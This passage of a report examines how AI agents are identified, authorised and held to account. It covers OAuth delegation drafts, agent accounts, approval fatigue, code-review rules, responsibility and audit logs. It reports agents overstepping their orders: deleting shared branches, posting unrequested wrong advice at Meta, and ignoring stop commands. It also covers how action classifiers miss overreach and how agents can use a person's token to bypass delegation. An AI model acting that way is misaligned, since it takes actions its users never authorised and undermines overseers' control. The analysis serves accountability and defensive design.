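The logic is more than thirty years old and RFC 8693 nearly seven, so recent work on agents has mostly applied them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on OAuth, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions require.

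The proposed delegation credential would be cryptographically signed and would contain the agent's identity and properties, information about the user, and the agent's permissions, including any limits on where they apply. A user could issue separate credentials for work and private life, which would let a service stop an assistant from using information in work documents to complete a personal form.

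An "act" claim does not have to include the agent's properties, but an imagined case in the paper shows why they might matter. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a physician's abilities and gives it all the patient records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and attaches a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. A check of the physician's permissions would not catch this error. If the credential had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

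*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper written for the OpenID Foundation and published in October 2025, recommends explicit "on-behalf-of" procedures instead of impersonation. According to the paper, existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present. They may be inadequate when an agent crosses organisational boundaries, works unattended for a long time or serves several people at once.

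The tokens shown above each have one subject, which makes them hard to use for an agent that serves several people. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from ten colleagues with different permissions and combine them into one task. It could use only the permissions they all share, which may be too few for the task, or the permissions of whoever spoke last, which would make the result depend on the order of the messages. South's paper found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

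### The state of the standards

The IETF has several Internet-Drafts for agents in progress, some closer to becoming standards than others. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months unless its authors update it.

The Identity Assertion grant deals with access across organisational boundaries. A company's employees usually log in to many outside applications through one identity provider, a central login service. When one of those applications wants data from another, however, the two normally connect directly and the identity provider doesn't see it. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, route the connection through the identity provider:

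1. The user logs in to the first application, which receives a signed statement of the user's identity.
2. The application exchanges that statement at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the other application's authorisation server.
3. That authorisation server checks the grant against its own policy and issues an access token.
4. The first application uses the token to make its request.

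The company can then control which applications, including agents, connect to which others. The user doesn't have to approve the connection again at the other application, which saves effort but also removes a chance to notice the connection.

The grant can leave attribution incomplete. It must identify the user and the client (the application requesting access), but the "act" claim is optional. An application may send an actor token, but the draft does not define how the identity provider should process it. Parecki and colleagues leave that to later extensions. They warn that a client might combine a valid user token with the token of an unrelated or less trusted actor to obtain a grant that overstates the actor's authority.

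Software developers are already implementing the draft, and Parecki (2026) told the working group in May that version 04 included feedback from several of them. That version was due to expire on 22 November 2026. The draft builds on a broader specification for passing identity and authorisation between domains, which is further along. The IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), a report on one implementation, recorded in June that the IETF's steering group had approved the broader specification and that it was awaiting publication.

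Inside one organisation, a request may pass through a dozen programs, and each could misuse or leak the original access token. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) replaces that token with one that lasts minutes or less and applies to one transaction. The new token must identify the subject and the program that requested it. It should also contain details that no program along the way can change undetected. In the draft's example, these details specify an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, so a compromised program could not raise the order to 1,000 without detection.

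By August, the working group had reached consensus on the Transaction Tokens draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues and planned to submit it to the steering group in December 2026, according to the draft's status page. The core draft has no dedicated field for an AI agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a separate IETF proposal from April, would add an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that set it to work. An agent that operates independently could omit the "principal" field.

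A third group of drafts comes from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) classifies an AI agent as a workload and gives every agent exactly one identifier, along with credentials that bind the identifier to a cryptographic key. The WIMSE group has since adopted this work, and by September it had replaced the draft with its own.

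The drafts still differ on where a token should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", the claim for the program that requested the token. McGuinness objects that one client registration may serve many agents. If a vendor registers its platform once and runs a thousand customers' agents through it, for example, the client identifier identifies only the platform. Parecki, Campbell and colleagues similarly caution that a client's identity is no substitute for the actor's, though Parecki and Campbell also worked on the draft that uses "client_id". The positions are compatible if every agent has its own registration, but a service cannot tell from the claim alone whether it does.

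### An agent with its own mailbox

Some companies give an agent its own user account so that it doesn't have to use a person's login. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's login service for organisations, supports this. Microsoft's documentation for the preview in late 2025 described agents that act under their own software identity, agents that act on behalf of a signed-in person, and agents with an additional account, which Microsoft called an "agent user".

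The additional account, called an agent user, exists because some products work only with users. A mailbox, a calendar or a place in a team chat normally belongs to a user account, and a service account can't simply take one over. An agent user can have all of these and join groups. It has no password and can log in only through the single agent identity that Microsoft's system links it to. The resulting token marks the account as a user, so services made for people accept it.

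Under the definitions in RFC 8693, an agent using such an account is the subject of its own token and is neither impersonating anyone nor acting by delegation. This is clearly better for attribution than the arrangement on Tom's laptop, because the log shows the agent's account and no employee has to deny the action.

However, the log doesn't show who requested the action. Suppose Tom has no right to drop the orders_old table, but an agent with its own account does. He emails the agent that the table is obsolete. The agent drops it, and the database service records a permitted action by the agent's account. Tom's part appears only in the email, if somebody keeps it. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used its own permissions to do something the requester had no right to do, but the agent's mailbox may accept requests from the whole company or even from outside it.

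The agent could refuse to act on such an email until Tom has logged in and delegated the task to it. The service would then check Tom's rights and reject the request. But few people would want to log in again just to have an agent arrange a meeting, so the agent will probably use its own account for its mail and calendar and a delegation token for other people's data. South's paper describes agents that alternate between the two and lists them among the unsolved problems of agent identity. A service can tell the two modes apart only if the agent uses a different token for each.

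An agent with a user account also gets permissions that nobody chose for it. If a manager shares a folder with all users in the company, the agent may get access too. Administrators have to look for rules that apply to all users and decide which ones should cover software.

### Where delegation tokens fall short

A delegation token identifies the right agent only if the harness, the software that runs the agent, sends the credential of the agent that is acting. The authorisation server can verify a credential, but the harness selects it. A harness that runs both a clean-up agent and a reporting agent could send the reporting agent's credential for both, through a fault or by design. Kasselman and colleagues describe checks on a program and its environment before it receives a credential, which make a false identity harder to obtain. These checks help establish which program is running, but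 they are much less useful for establishing why its language model chose a particular command.

An agent may also bypass delegation by using a person's own token, as the coding agent on Tom's laptop can. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to credentials. That requirement would stop a model from copying a key into a command, but the tools the agent runs could still use the key.

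Many older services will ignore the extra "act" field. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require recipients of a transaction token to ignore claims they do not understand, and the JSON Web Token, the format OAuth commonly uses, has the same general rule. This lets new tokens work with old software, but a service without code for "act" reads "sub": "maria", applies Maria's rights and logs her name. This turns delegation into impersonation without producing an error.

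The scope claim offers some protection, because services that check scopes will enforce it even if they don't recognise an actor. If the authorisation server leaves "tables.drop" out of the agent's token, the agent cannot drop the table at such a service. McGuinness proposes that services publish whether they support actor information, which would let an authorisation server withhold tokens for those that don't.

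Even a modern service may not pass the names on to the next system. If the company's new service connects to PostgreSQL through one account of its own, the database log will show only that account, not Maria or her agent. The service has to record them in its own log, and investigators have to match the two logs.

The hardest limit of delegation is that it shows which powers Maria gave the agent, but not whether she wanted a particular use of them. This would remain true even if all the software worked perfectly. Suppose she asks the agent to remove unused tables and delegates the right to drop them. The agent picks orders_old because no program has read it for eleven months, but has no information that the accountants need it every December. Every check succeeds, and the delegation token correctly identifies Maria and the agent.

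Some proposals would tie permission to a single operation. In a 2026 draft published through the IETF, a service that receives a sensitive request can answer with a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to an authorisation server, which gets a person's approval if needed and issues a transaction token as evidence of authorisation. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, SUDP, that binds the user's approval to a standardised description of an operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description.

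These methods keep the agent from approving its own request. Kasselman and colleagues likewise say that a confirmation in the agent's own window is not enough. The agent has to turn it into an approval from the authorisation server, for example through a notification on the user's phone. If the notification showed the table's name and that the accountants had last used it in December, Maria would have a fair chance of stopping the mistake. South's paper predicts that users will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and will start approving them by reflex.

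## When an agent's action counts as a person's own

A valid delegation token shows that Maria let her agent drop tables. If the agent drops orders_old, her manager still has to decide whether to treat the deletion as hers. Everyday phrases such as "Maria did it" don't settle this, because they can describe several connections between a person and an action.

### Five relations to an action

A person performs an action if she chooses it and carries it out herself, as Maria does when she types DROP TABLE. She orders it if she tells another party to do it, and approves it if another party proposes that specific action and waits for her consent. She can stop it if she would learn of it in time and has a way to prevent it. She merely owns the login if her credential opened the session and none of the other cases applies.

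Several relations can hold at once. Maria might order a clean-up, for example, and then approve each deletion.

| Case | Performs | Orders | Approves | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria copies a chatbot's DROP TABLE command into her terminal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tom presses a key to let his agent run a script | No | The task, but not the script | Yes | Yes, until he presses the key |
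| Maria's agent drops a table while she sleeps | No | A clean-up of unused tables | No | No |
| An agent still uses the key of an analyst who changed jobs and forgot about it | No | Not any more | No | No |

A person is connected to one specific command only if she performs or approves it. An order describes what she wants done, and many different commands might fit that description. If she could have stopped an action, she is connected to it only through her failure to stop it. The analyst in the last row has none of these connections and only owns the login.

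### How far an order reaches

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its AI agents went further than employees wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's March 2026 post about its coding agent, gives several examples. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project that developers keep in Git. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

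Each user ordered something, and the agent acted on one possible reading of it. For such cases, Anthropic built a classifier, a second model that checks Claude Code's actions and treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That rule is sensible for blocking dangerous commands but too strict for deciding whose action something was, since nobody can delegate a task without leaving some choices open. For that purpose, an order plausibly covers the steps a competent colleague would take without checking back. Maria's order would cover searching for tables that no program reads, but probably not dropping orders_old, because an experienced administrator would have asked the accountants first.

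This judgement is hard even with a full record of what the user typed. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overreached, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), for instance, does not mention overwriting the history on the shared server. An investigator who reads the same record after an accident has more time but must also decide whether the user consented.

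### Being able to stop it

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues that effective oversight requires a person to be able to intervene when it matters, but not to approve every action. To intervene, the person must be aware of the need, have enough time to act, and have a working way to do so.

At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen could hardly have prevented it. In another case, the user had time to object but her method of stopping the agent failed. According to Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an experimental agent control of her computer, and it nearly wiped her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. A typed instruction works only if the agent follows it. Ending the agent's process or withdrawing its access token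 does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Notice is the least common of the three where people run many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

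The February study offers some evidence that experienced users keep watch. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted in around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is a fair reading. But the figure covers only the times users noticed something, and there is no count of how often they should have. Also, 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with oversight.

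### The unasked-for advice at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without asking. Only the engineer was supposed to see it, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. Engineers without the proper authorisation could access large amounts of company and user data for almost two hours, Landymore reports. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had misused user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

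The agent performed the first of the incident's two actions, which was posting. The engineer had ordered an analysis but not a post, and had approved nothing. Even if the agent used the engineer's account, the engineer's strongest remaining connection to the post is having set the agent to work with the ability to post.

The employee who followed the advice performed the second action, the change that exposed the data. Meta's spokesperson said, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The spokesperson also said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply. The data would not have been exposed if the employee had checked first.

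Even if all of that is true, the agent acted when it published the answer, and nobody had asked it to. If it had shown the answer only to the engineer, the engineer could have read it before anyone acted on it. Meta, like Amazon in its account of the Cost Explorer outage, named one of several things that would have prevented the harm. The disclaimer showed readers where the advice came from, but that did little to help them judge whether it was right.

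An employee who makes a change on an AI agent's recommendation has still made the change, and a log that names the employee is correct. But the judgement behind a person's action may not be their own. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each participant analysed data with an AI coding agent, then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know that its position had been assigned.

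Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but a coin flip had determined most of the analysis. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial was small and covered a single task, but it suggests that employees may be honestly mistaken when they tell an investigator that a decision was their own.

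### What an approval is worth as evidence

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic did not say how many prompts either percentage was based on. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so such a high rate does not prove that people approve without reading.

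Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%.

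Developers protecting their own systems may do better, because a bad command in the test environment had no consequences for the testers. But the low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the post announced a feature that replaces the prompts.

These figures allow a rough calculation of what an approval adds to an investigator's knowledge. Suppose that a user would, after careful reading, refuse one command in a hundred. If users approve 97% of the other commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of the unwanted ones, then:

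P(unwanted | approved) = (0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.009

The approval lowers the chance that the command was unwanted only from 1% to about 0.9%, so it gives the investigator almost no new information. Approval by a reviewer who caught nine in ten unwanted commands would have lowered the chance to about 0.1%. The two approval rates come from different groups of people, so the result is only an illustration, but modest changes to the rates would not alter it much.

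NIST calls this problem consent fatigue and compares it to a known login attack in which a thief who has a victim's password keeps sending notifications to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to accept requests by reflex, even without an attacker. Companies ask for approval partly to get non-repudiation and accountability, and NIST warns that reflexive approval undermines both. It also warns that an agent that can ask its user for input may ask for a password and could then impersonate the user.

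People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of those who rejected a plan presumably wanted a different design and saw no danger, but they had at least read it. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. However, a plan is more like a general instruction than a list of commands, so the agent still has to fill in the details.

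Many users have stopped approving each action individually. Among users in the February study who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands in advance. Often the rule allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

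On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's manual, explains that the classifier "reviews actions instead of you". The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it also favors auto mode.

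Auto mode therefore looks safer than what most users were doing. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode returns to manual prompts only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Until then, Tom has ordered a task and may be able to stop it, but he has not approved any particular command, and his company should not record that he did.

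### What a touch on a hardware key shows

A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop and holds a cryptographic key that software cannot copy. Many models have a metal contact that the user must touch before the device will sign anything. The touch looks like good evidence that a person was present, since a software agent cannot physically touch the contact.

Web Authentication, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for logging in with such devices, specifies what the signature covers. When Tom logs in to his cloud provider, the provider sends a new random number, called a challenge. His browser passes the device a digest of data that includes the challenge and the site's address. After Tom touches the contact, the device signs the digest together with data of its own, including a bit called "user present". A separate bit, "user verified", shows that the device or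 laptop also checked something that identifies the user, such as a PIN or a fingerprint.

The provider can conclude that Tom's security key took part in this login and that something touched it. A simple touch does not show whose finger it was, because the contact only detects skin. A PIN or fingerprint check helps establish who was there, but neither the touch nor the check shows what Tom thought he was authorising. Most keys have no screen, so if his agent starts a connection to a server just when he expects to make one himself, he sees the same blinking light and touches the key.

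The bigger limitation is that one touch, like any second factor at login, covers everything the agent does for the rest of the session. A company could require a touch for every sensitive command, but Tom would then touch the key as automatically as he presses "approve". An approval tied to a single operation, as in the research system SUDP, is better evidence. European Union rules require this kind of approval for most electronic payments. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the bank must tie the authentication code to both, so that changing either invalidates the code. The database equivalent would be a code valid only for dropping orders_old.

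Some approvals reach a company by voice or video, where a touch doesn't help. Khoury and Cerda (2026), in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, warn that fraudsters can convincingly simulate phone calls and virtual meetings. They want systems to store each human authorisation in a separate record with the person's identity, the method of authentication and evidence that a real person was present, and to link that record to what the agent did next. Their employer, Pindrop, works on fraud in call centres and virtual meetings, so it has a stake in such requirements. The proposal would help against an impostor, but it would not catch a genuine employee who approves without reading.

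### Separation of duties when a colleague is an agent

Separation of duties prevents any one party from both making and approving a sensitive change. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the reasoning in 1975, calling the principle "separation of privilege" and using the example of a lock that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

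On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, a developer proposes a change in a pull request. A company can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges the change into the main code, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, could have let developers get around this rule. When Tom assigns Copilot a task, it writes the code and opens the pull request under its own name. Tom is not formally the author, so he could have approved work he had requested himself.

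GitHub closed this gap from the start. During the 2025 preview, people could not approve pull requests they had initiated by assigning the task, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. Under the current rule, in *Review output from Copilot*, Tom's approval "won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer must approve. For this purpose, GitHub treats ordering a change the same as making it, even if Tom has not written a line. That seems right, because Tom chose the task and has an interest in finishing it.

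The rule prevents Tom from being both author and reviewer, but it can't guarantee that the other party is a person. Suppose his colleague Priya runs an agent that reviews code under her login. Tom's agent submits a change as Tom, and Priya's agent approves it as Priya. GitHub records Tom as the author and Priya as the reviewer, although neither of them has read the code.

Companies can now also let a machine approve code changes openly. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot's reviews count as required approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new change to the code cancels an earlier approval. A few days before, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub did not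 say in the September announcement whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change. If it does, a company that requires one approval could meet that requirement without anyone reading the code.

The two checks in such an arrangement may miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). If the second misses exactly what the first misses, both will miss 20%. Two instances of one model probably fall somewhere in between, and a company would have to measure where. An automated reviewer reads every line and does not get tired after fifty prompts, but it makes more sense as an addition to human approval than as a replacement, at least for files that control access or payments.

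GitHub has also loosened a related control. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, wait until a person clicks a button to approve them. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off this wait, which had been slowing tests of Copilot's work (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). If they do, an employee who assigns Copilot a task still orders the work but no longer approves the workflows it triggers.

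### Who deserves the blame

Suppose the company has established who did what in the orders_old case: Maria ordered a clean-up, the agent chose the table, and nobody approved the deletion. Philosophers and social scientists have disagreed for decades about whether an action like this counts as the person's own.

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. People can meet this condition with a conventional machine, because its maker fixes its behaviour and its operator can learn it from the manual. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, so society must give up such machines or accept a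 gap in which nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

Today's agents do not quite fit this description. Developers normally finish training a language model before customers use it, and the model stays the same during a task. But its behaviour depends on everything it reads along the way, so Maria still can't predict the commands.

One objection is that the user doesn't need to predict the agent's specific actions. She could foresee that an agent with the right to drop tables might drop the wrong one, and she or an administrator controlled whether it had that right. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports this objection, arguing that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow with its capability. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) similarly holds that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on how people choose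 to assign responsibility for the technology.

Matthias could reply that this makes Maria responsible for taking a risk, which is less serious than destroying the accounts. If she took sensible precautions and the agent still found a way to do damage, blaming her for the damage would be unfair. The reply has some force, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than the one Matthias described. At PocketOS and in the Cost Explorer outage, somebody had made an ordinary mistake by leaving a powerful token in a file or giving a role too many permissions.

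The failings there belonged to different people. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, calls this the problem of "many hands". Several people contribute to a harm, but no single contribution looks serious enough to deserve the blame. Nissenbaum's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, the lack of hardware safeguards and a poor response to early reports all played a part. At Meta, the contributors would include whoever let the agent post to the forum, the engineer who ran it, the employee who followed the advice, and whoever made it possible for one employee's change to expose so much data.

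Each of them can still bear substantial responsibility, because one person's responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink when others share it, as Nissenbaum argues. The practical remedy is to assign duties before an accident, making one person answerable for the agent's permissions and another for reviewing its work.

Without such assignments, the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A human operator who had limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it was shut. Early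 accounts of the accident stressed the operators' errors.

Tom is in a similar position when he approves a one-line command without seeing the long script it runs. His approval is a poor reason to single him out if most people would have approved the same command after approving fifty others, as Anthropic's testers did.

But the nearest person can deserve the blame. A developer who switches off the prompts and gives an agent the production password has made a choice that most colleagues would have advised against. To tell this case from Tom's, a manager can ask what the person could see, how long they had to decide, and whether they chose the arrangement or only worked under it. The employee at Meta falls somewhere in between. They apparently had time to check the advice and knew that it came from a bot, but had not decided to let the bot publish unreviewed advice.

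### What the law attributes to people and firms

The main US rules for contracts formed by electronic agents come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms.

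Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". This can be shown in any way, including by how effective a security procedure was. A login is therefore evidence of attribution but does not settle it. The act need not be a keystroke. For example, if a computer is programmed to order goods when stock runs low, the official commentary attributes the order to the computer's owner. It treats an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results.

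Suppose the mail-order company's purchasing agent orders 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000. The company will probably have to honour the contract, although nobody there placed or approved the order. The Act lets an individual, such as a customer who types an extra zero, escape the consequences of some mistakes made when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly and returns what they received. This exception does not cover a mistake made by the company's own agent.

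The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an action is attributable.

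Neither statute applies to the deletion of Maria's table, because deleting one's own data is not a transaction with anyone. If the deletion harmed a customer, the dispute would fall under the general law of liability. California changed that law with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. If a plaintiff claims that artificial intelligence caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue as a defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

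AB 316 blocks the legal version of Matthias's gap, in which everyone blames the machine. It does not make the defendant automatically liable, because the plaintiff must still prove the case. The defendant can present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The company could argue, for instance, that the agent's developer had ignored a known defect, and the court would then have to resolve the problem of many hands.

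The law also tends to protect the employee from having to pay for the damage. Employers are generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, and section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs. A customer would therefore normally pursue the company rather than Maria. She has less protection against being fired, because most American workers are employed at will. In most states, the company could dismiss her over the deletion without showing that she performed, ordered or approved it.

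## What a log entry can prove about who acted

Courts, auditors and managers who are trying to be fair want proof of who acted, and they usually start with the log. An entry that names Maria might support the claim that someone or something used her credential, the stronger claim that she used it herself, or the claim that she meant to drop orders_old. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

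A log is good evidence that someone or something presented Maria's credential, provided the server's software works and nobody has altered the log. As with Tom's key, the log shows that she presented the credential herself only if nobody and nothing else could have. Her intent is even harder to establish, because even if she typed the command herself, she may have confused orders_old with another table.

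The busier Maria's agents are, the weaker the log is as evidence of what she did herself. If they run 1,920 commands a day, like the developer's four agents in the earlier example, and she types another 80, she typed only 4% of the 2,000 commands logged under her name. A typical entry is then very weak evidence that she acted, unless something else in it, such as the hour or the machine's address, distinguishes her commands from the agents'.

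### One deletion, four log entries

Suppose orders_old disappears at 02:14, and the company has set up access in one of four ways. The service in front of the database would write one of these lines:

```
02:14:07 user=maria action=drop table=orders_old
02:14:07 user=db_maint action=drop table=orders_old
02:14:07 user=maria actor=cleanup-agent action=drop table=orders_old
02:14:07 user=agent-07 action=drop table=orders_old
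```

Here db_maint is a service account that two administrators, several scripts and an agent share, and agent-07 is an account the company made for one agent.

| Arrangement | Who or what may have acted | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's own login | Maria, or any program running as her | Records from her laptop, including the agent's transcript |
| Shared service account | Any person or program that has the credential | A record of who was using the credential that night |
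| Delegated token | The clean-up agent, with authority from Maria | Maria's instruction, and proof that the harness sent the right agent's credential |
| Agent's own account | The agent | The request that set the agent to work |

Maria's own login used to give the best evidence of the four, because it identified a person who could explain the command. It still gives the best evidence in a company that can show it keeps agents off staff accounts.

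The shared service account is the worst arrangement for identifying who acted, with or without agents. Some companies keep the password in a vault, a program that lends it to one person at a time and records each loan. An investigator can compare the loan records with the log. The comparison fails if an administrator has copied the password into a script, because the script can log in without borrowing the password from the vault.

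A delegated token, which identifies both the user and the agent, answers more of the investigator's questions than the other three. The useful evidence may still lie in several systems. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from a company that sells login software, recommends giving each run of an agent an identifier and carrying it through every log:

```
02:11:40 login-system run=8841 user=maria approval=granted
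02:14:07 orders-db run=8841 user=maria actor=cleanup-agent action=drop table=orders_old
```

The shared run number connects an approval at 02:11 with a deletion at 02:14. Without it, an investigator would have to guess from the times which approval led to the deletion, and on a busy night dozens might fit. But the agent's software passes the number along, so a fault there can attach a deletion to the wrong approval.

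When the agent has its own account, the log entry shows that the agent, rather than an employee, issued the command. But the entry would look the same if the developers had replaced the model behind agent-07 last week or rewritten its standing instructions. Anyone investigating why the agent dropped the table needs to know which model and instructions were in use at 02:14. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, advises companies to make every meaningful action traceable to the agent, the person or system that initiated it, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment and policies under which the agent ran. None of the four entries above contains all of this information.

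Companies use several of these arrangements at once. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an Alliance survey in which organisations could choose more than one answer. The most common answer, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which belongs to a piece of software and may cover one agent or many. Another 43% had agents on shared service accounts, 36% gave an agent its own identity, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. When an agent does something unintended, only 6% of the organisations assign responsibility to the user who started it. In some companies, then, the log probably names an employee whom the company would not hold responsible.

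### What audit rules ask for

Most logging rules require a company to identify an account's user, but few deal with a program that acts through a person's account.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, applies to US federal agencies, and many companies also adopt it. Its control on audit record content, AU-3, requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of "any individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" associated with it. NIST's definition of a subject includes processes and devices as well as people. If the clean-up agent issued the command, it was a subject associated with the event, so an entry that names only Maria arguably does not meet AU-3.

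Another control in the catalogue, AU-10, covers non-repudiation. It requires irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions, which each organisation specifies. The phrase in parentheses was harmless when processes did what their users told them. But if the control is read literally, an organisation could satisfy it with evidence that either Maria or her agent dropped the table, even when the dispute is over which of them did it. NIST includes AU-10 only in its baseline for high-impact systems, where a failure could have severe or catastrophic effects, so the catalogue does not require many of the organisations that follow it to produce such evidence.

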